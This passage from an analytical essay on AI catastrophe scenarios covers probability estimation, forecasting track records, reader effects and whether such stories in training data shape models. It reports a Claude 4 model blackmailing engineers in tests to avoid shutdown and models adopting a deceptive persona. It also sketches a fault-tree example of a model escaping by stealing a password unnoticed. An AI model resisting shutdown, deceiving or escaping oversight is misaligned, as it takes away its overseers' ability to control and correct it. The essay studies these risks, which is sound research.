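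The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid can spread to the financial system. They think a more complicated model could handle this. They also point out that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a kind of harm that people haven't imagined. In that case, describing more catastrophes would make those not yet described more likely.

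Their rule is to keep writing stories as long as the next one's expected benefit is greater than its cost. This is more sensible than AI Impacts' rule of revising until critics stop objecting, but it requires the organisers to estimate the value of a story nobody has thought of yet.

Carpenter and colleagues haven't tested their theory on data. They say the best way to find out whether the process is useless is to try it. A trial wouldn't have to wait for an AI catastrophe. Writers and underwriters could describe several hundred serious cyberattacks and industrial accidents that might happen next year, and give each a probability. A year later, anyone could check whether about 5% of the events given a 5% chance had happened. This would show whether the process works for ordinary disasters, though it might still fail for extinction.

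### Estimating the steps separately

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also want to combine scenarios with estimates, but they emphasise integration, whereas Carpenter and colleagues emphasise independence. They would design each scenario for estimation from the start by dividing it into steps that people can quantify. The two approaches are compatible, because writers could divide a story into steps and then leave the underwriters to assess it on their own.

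Among other tools, Touzet and colleagues recommend the fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose a model can escape only if it obtains a password, either by hacking or from an insider, and nobody notices the transfer. The model could then escape through either of two combinations: hacking plus an unnoticed transfer, or an insider plus an unnoticed transfer. Better monitoring would block both, since both require that nobody notices the transfer.

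This approach is promising for unprecedented events because some of the steps have happened before. Insiders have stolen files, for example, and companies have failed to notice break-ins, so both have base rates. Where there are no records, experts can sometimes base an estimate on test results. In a study that Touzet and colleagues describe, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack. Their answers gave a probability for that part of a scenario, based on the model's test performance.

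Touzet and colleagues warn against treating steps or attempts as independent. An attacker whose first 100 phishing messages fail can learn from them, so the 101st may be more likely to succeed. The researchers suggest using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how each event's probability depends on the events that influence it.

Nuclear engineers have used similar methods for decades. In 1975, the American Reactor Safety Study combined equipment failure rates with estimates of human error, and concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation. Four years later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so at the study's rate the chance of a meltdown was about 2%. But the accident involved a small coolant leak and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified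 as important dangers. The study seems to have been better at finding the paths to a meltdown than at estimating how often one would happen.

Scenarios about AI have less reliable inputs. A manufacturer can test a thousand pumps to see how often they fail, but an AI might hide its faults during a test. Experts have much less evidence for judging a step such as "the AI conceals its goals from its developers". Touzet and colleagues caution that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones. They favour methods that show how far the experts' estimates differ, so that decision-makers don't mistake guesses for measurements.

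### What a good track record shows

Readers might also trust a catastrophe scenario because its author has been right before. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" is the best-known case. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded all 35 of the predictions it contains for 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
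| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader called these results impressive, which seems fair for a text written more than a year before ChatGPT. The share of correct predictions fell each year, but there were so few predictions that this could be chance. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo told Collier that the method had worked better than he expected.

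Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokingly says that Daniel Kokotajlo got everything right in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and then lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he expected hadn't appeared. This isn't an independent review, because Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

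In October 2023, Kokotajlo withdrew his prediction that customers would get companies to let chatbots talk more freely. He thought the companies would resist, because only a few would control the best models and customers would have nowhere better to go. He said he could probably have worked this out in 2021 by thinking about it longer. In a catastrophe scenario, this kind of mistake matters more than a wrong date, because the ending depends on how companies and governments respond to pressure.

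People also pay attention to "What 2026 looks like" partly because it predicted events well. If 40 people had written such scenarios and each had a 5% chance of predicting this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's ability, because he already had a reputation when he published it.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most qualitative predictions were on pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.

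The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of these were roughly on schedule. All 15 have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project preferred to average the categories, so that computing power wouldn't count for almost half the total, and got between 58% and 66%. In July 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to closer to 75%. A team member said in a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the original grading.

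The choice of average changes the dates considerably. In *AI 2027*, the final rush to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and takes about a year. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months would become about 32, and the rush would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from spring 2027 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its own estimate is later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

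Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest. Participants expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The *AI 2027* team also overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue, so its near-term predictions may reflect views that many forecasters shared.

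A year after *AI 2027* was published, the unofficial *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rated four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. According to the tracker, risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. If so, the scenario has the order of some causes and effects wrong, and the percentage of correct predictions wouldn't show that.

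Such totals also don't reflect how much the plot depends on each prediction. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but AI Futures Project now estimates that the top American company leads by only zero to two months. This counts as one error in a list of predictions, but the plot depends on that lead much more than on any 2025 benchmark score.

Even if all of a scenario's predictions for 2025 came true, that would be weak evidence about whether AI eventually takes over. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to fast progress that ends in a takeover, 30% to fast progress that humans control, and 60% to slow progress. Suppose also that the scenario's early predictions have an 80% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If they come true, the three probabilities become 18%, 55% and 27%.

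The takeover now looks more likely only because fast progress looks more likely. Human control is still three times as likely as a takeover, because 2025 looks the same in both futures. Evidence can distinguish between them only if it is more likely in one than in the other. The revenue of AI companies probably doesn't meet this condition, but how those companies respond when a model deceives them might.

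### Questions with earlier deadlines

Writers can make a scenario easier to test by turning some of its steps into forecasting questions. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, did this with AI Pathways, a pair of hopeful scenarios for 2035. In one, people mostly use AI as a tool that doesn't act on its own. In the other, many groups develop AI with an emphasis on defence against its dangers. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions tied to these scenarios, so people who didn't write the scenarios can estimate the probability of individual developments and later compare their estimates with what happened.

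But separate questions don't give the probability of a whole path. If forecasters give two steps a 30% chance each, the chance that both happen could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Adding a conditional question, such as "If the first step happens by 2028, will the second happen by 2030?", would let readers calculate that chance. But nobody can score the answers if the first step doesn't happen, and catastrophe scenarios contain many steps that probably won't. Questions about extinction are even worse, because a forecaster who correctly predicts it can't collect a reward.

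In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that could be answered early and would change people's minds about AI risk. For eight weeks it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

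The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the best of these questions to close the gap between the two groups by an average of only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

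An example with invented numbers shows why even a good crux may achieve so little. A concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that testers find such an AI by 2030 at 50%. This person would move to 24% if testers found one and to 16% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the discovery at only 10%, and would move to 1% if testers found such an AI and to almost zero if they didn't.

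If testers don't find such an AI, the gap shrinks from about 20 points to 16. If they do, it grows to 23, because the discovery worries the concerned person more than the sceptic. If the chance of discovery is 30%, halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap is 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × 16, or about 18 points. They would therefore expect to still disagree widely after learning whether testers had found one.

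Neither group in the real study moved much towards the other. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, which a short-term question can't settle. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics' median probability that AI would severely harm humanity in that time was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore seem to have been more doubtful that such harm would come soon than that it could happen at all. These estimates date from the months after ChatGPT's release, and the same people might give quite different ones today.

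Someone who publishes a catastrophe scenario could still look for better cruxes among its steps. Suppose the plot depends on a company continuing to use a model after finding that the model has deceived its testers. The writer could ask both people who find the ending believable and people who don't how likely it is that a company will do this by the end of 2028. Both groups should also say how their estimate of the overall risk would change if this happened and if it didn't. If neither outcome would change anyone's estimate, the writer should choose a different step.

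## What publishing catastrophe stories does to readers and to AI systems

Many people write catastrophe stories to make the public or a government take a danger seriously, rather than to look for cruxes that would help show who is right about AI risk. *Agentic Mess*, by an AI Safety Camp team, took some of its inspiration from accounts of how two films affected Ronald Reagan in 1983. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". After seeing *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and told him the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

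A film prompted Reagan's question, and people who knew the real computers answered it. The film's exaggerations did little harm because someone checked how real the danger was before the government acted.

### Moving readers and testing beliefs

*AI 2027* aims to be accurate and to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, though it says it isn't "a recommendation or exhortation". The two aims are compatible, but they give an editor different reasons to cut material.

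To shorten a scenario meant to move readers, an editor should cut the definitions, the months in which little happens, and the alternatives the writers considered and rejected. But most of that material is needed to test the story, while the dialogue is not. *AI 2027* compromises by putting much of the technical explanation in boxes that readers can leave closed. This is sensible, but readers in a hurry will miss the box that explains why the forecast becomes much less certain after 2026.

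Stories change beliefs, though usually not by much. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and agreement with the beliefs it favours. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a random person exposed to the narrative would hold such a belief more strongly than a random person who wasn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the narrative had no effect.

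Experiments that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000 are more worrying for anyone who relies on readers to find mistakes. People who became more absorbed in a story agreed more with its implications and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Telling them that the story was fiction made no detectable difference. Perhaps uncritical people get absorbed more easily. But engaging prose may also reduce the number of realism critiques without making the scenario more realistic, so a project could send reviewers a plain outline of events with dates and add the engaging prose after they have finished.

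### A date in the title

Most people who hear about a scenario never read it, and they may remember only its title. *Inc* ran a headline saying that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. AI Futures Project lists this headline among its examples of bad reporting. Even in the scenario's darker ending, humanity doesn't end until 2030.

Scott Alexander tried to prevent this kind of reading on the day of publication. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of events going at least that fast. The foreword on the scenario's website had no note about the team's later median dates until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

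One passage in the scenario makes the misreading easier. It describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything over the course of 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess", though the change could be up to about five times slower or faster. "Median" seems to refer to how long the change takes, not the year it happens, but a reader who sees the word near "2027" could easily conclude that the team's median date was 2027. A subtitle with the one-in-five figure would have been duller but much harder to misquote.

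### The charge of fan fiction

The linguist Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, objects to the whole genre. She calls *AI 2027* "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" because, she argues, it borrows a world from Nick Bostrom and others who write about superintelligence, makes sense only to people who know that world, and presents the result as original non-fiction. She has no objection to fan fiction itself, whose writers borrow another author's characters and setting and can rely on readers to know that world already. She also considers *AI 2027* a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers.

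The charge of disguise is the weaker part of her criticism, since *AI 2027* is labeled a scenario and presented as one of many possible futures. Her point about borrowed worlds is stronger, because an outside reader might question a premise that insiders share, and none of the benefits scenario's editors did. Still, a shared background doesn't make a premise false. Papers on heart disease also rely on a great deal that outsiders would want explained. To refute *AI 2027*, a critic has to name a premise and give a reason to reject it.

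*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) makes the criticism in a more scholarly way. The researchers searched two academic databases for work on existential risk from AI and found 233 results, ending with 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. In these papers they found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who described how a writer can begin by saying that a certain machine would be dangerous if it existed, and a few pages later treat the danger as something that needs a response now.

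This is a useful warning for scenario editors, who by the tenth month of a story can easily forget what was assumed in the first. It would help to list the assumptions the plot depends on at the top of the story. But the review doesn't assess *AI 2027*. The researchers ran their search in September 2024 and excluded websites and blogs. Some of the papers they criticise also link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, which the plot of *AI 2027* doesn't need. All 81 papers had passed peer review, so the results also weaken Tyler Cowen's suggestion that the *AI 2027* team should have published through a journal.

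Bareis and his colleagues also describe critics' concern that talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from harms that AI already causes. Whether the concern is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much attention talk of it takes from other problems, and even a realistic scenario doesn't establish either.

Defenders of catastrophe scenarios claim less for them than critics suppose. When Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, he said that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible, comparing it to predicting a third world war, but still considers it worthwhile, as the US military does when it games out a conflict over Taiwan. The comparison supports exploring the future, but planners for Taiwan know which ships and missiles each side has. Nobody has comparable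 information about superintelligence, as *AI 2027* accepts when it says that its subject is even further from past cases.

### Stories as training data

Published scenarios can also end up in the text that AI companies use to train their models. During pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and in doing so learns how all sorts of characters behave, including fictional AIs. During post-training, the developer rewards the behaviour it wants. Researchers worry that a model in an unfamiliar situation will act as the AI in a story would, and in many stories the AI turns on people. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

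Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, studies the idea that writing about AI risk can teach models to misbehave. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had written about AI risk. The writers may have predicted the behavior correctly, or researchers may find only what they look for. But Anthropic has reported a case that suggests the writing itself can influence models. During training, a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had learned from the published transcripts.

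For this reason, some readers told the *AI 2027* team that it shouldn't write about misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents about Claude cheating at its tasks. The model then cheated more, but later training aimed at its behaviour removed nearly all the increase.

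In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea from the start of training. They built language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and changed only the text about AI. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice and behaved either badly or well. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. One scenario came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor.

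| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had a small effect, and only on questions that resembled them. Random answers would have scored 50%, so 51% doesn't suggest a strong preference for misbehaving. After post-training, the model given these examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, but some versions that received the examples late in pretraining stayed worse. The filtered model's better scores suggest that existing text about AI does some harm, but the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the scores don't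 show how much of that harm comes from stories.

The good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues caution that choosing between two written answers is far simpler than acting in the world.

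The documents they added came to about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main part of pretraining. A 50,000-token scenario would have to appear 100,000 times to match that. This supports AI Futures Project's claim that a single story adds very little to the training data.

Its claim about Claude has held up less well. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that post-training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that in a related test the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post had suggested much the same explanation.

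Anthropic then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in the tests, and improvements of this kind survived further training. This doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because training can reduce a behavior whatever its cause. To test that explanation, researchers would have to remove those stories from pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped. Anthropic nevertheless said in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, that it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil.

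*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can override what a model has learned from documents. The experiments used models with up to 110 billion parameters in a fictional setting where the model assigns ships to trade routes. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs money. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, that model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

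This setting has nothing to do with evil AI, so the result applies only loosely to stories about it. The result suggests that documents matter most when later training doesn't settle a question, which fits Anthropic's account of the blackmail. It also suggests that a little contrary training can undo the influence of both bad and good stories.

AI Futures Project argues that if the problem proves serious, AI companies should clean their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing misalignment. That seems right. Companies can also add good stories about AI themselves, as Tice and colleagues did when they generated almost 15 million documents. A scenario project that wrote happier endings to improve future models would undermine its test of what is likely to happen. A simpler precaution is to give its AIs invented names. An expert told AI Futures Project that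 text about a specific, named model may be more of a concern than text about AI in general, because a later model could identify with the named one.

### Details that could help someone do harm

A catastrophe scenario may also describe how an AI evades the people monitoring it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in Transformer's article for keeping discussions of security measures out of training data, because an AI that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. The same reasoning applies to human readers with bad intentions.

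In a 2011 paper, Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be a specific piece of data, such as a design, or the general idea that something is possible. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public can also be a hazard, because it shows people which of many public facts is worth their time.

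An amateur's first draft of a catastrophe scenario is often fairly safe because its methods wouldn't work. In response to critiques of its realism, writers replace steps that would fail with steps that might succeed. This can make the scenario a better test of assumptions about AI risk, but also a better set of instructions for causing harm.

A maintainer can often avoid this by describing what a step does in the plot and leaving out how. If thieves in a story steal a painting from a museum, the text can say that two people prepare for a month, the alarm doesn't go off, and nobody notices until morning. It can name the people who might have stopped them, such as the night guard, without explaining how the thieves got past the alarm. To check whether the plot needs the method, the maintainer can imagine a different one that takes the same time, money and number of people and is equally hard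 to notice. If nothing else in the story changes, the maintainer can leave the method out.

*AI 2027* gives no recipe for the AI's biological weapon, its most dangerous step, though it describes the theft of Agent-2 in detail. The omission is clearly right, but it prevents biologists from checking the weapon the way security engineers can check the theft. A maintainer could show a dangerous step to a few specialists in private, then publish how many of them saw it, what resources they thought it needed and how likely they considered it. Other readers would have to trust the specialists, but they would at least have specific estimates to dispute.

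Open editing makes this harder, because the hazard may first appear in a comment. A critic who says that a step would fail, and then explains what would work, has published the method even if the maintainer never puts it in the story. Deleting the comment may not help, since a Git repository keeps old versions and anyone who forked it has a copy. A project therefore needs a private address for such objections before it invites the public in. It also needs a maintainer to read proposed changes to the dangerous steps before anyone else can see them, which rules out free editing for those steps because changes would appear at once.

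Too much secrecy would also protect bad plots from criticism and keep defenders from learning about their own weaknesses. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the problem. A scenario's maintainer can do the same when a step depends on a weakness that somebody can repair. If nobody can, the maintainer should leave the method out.
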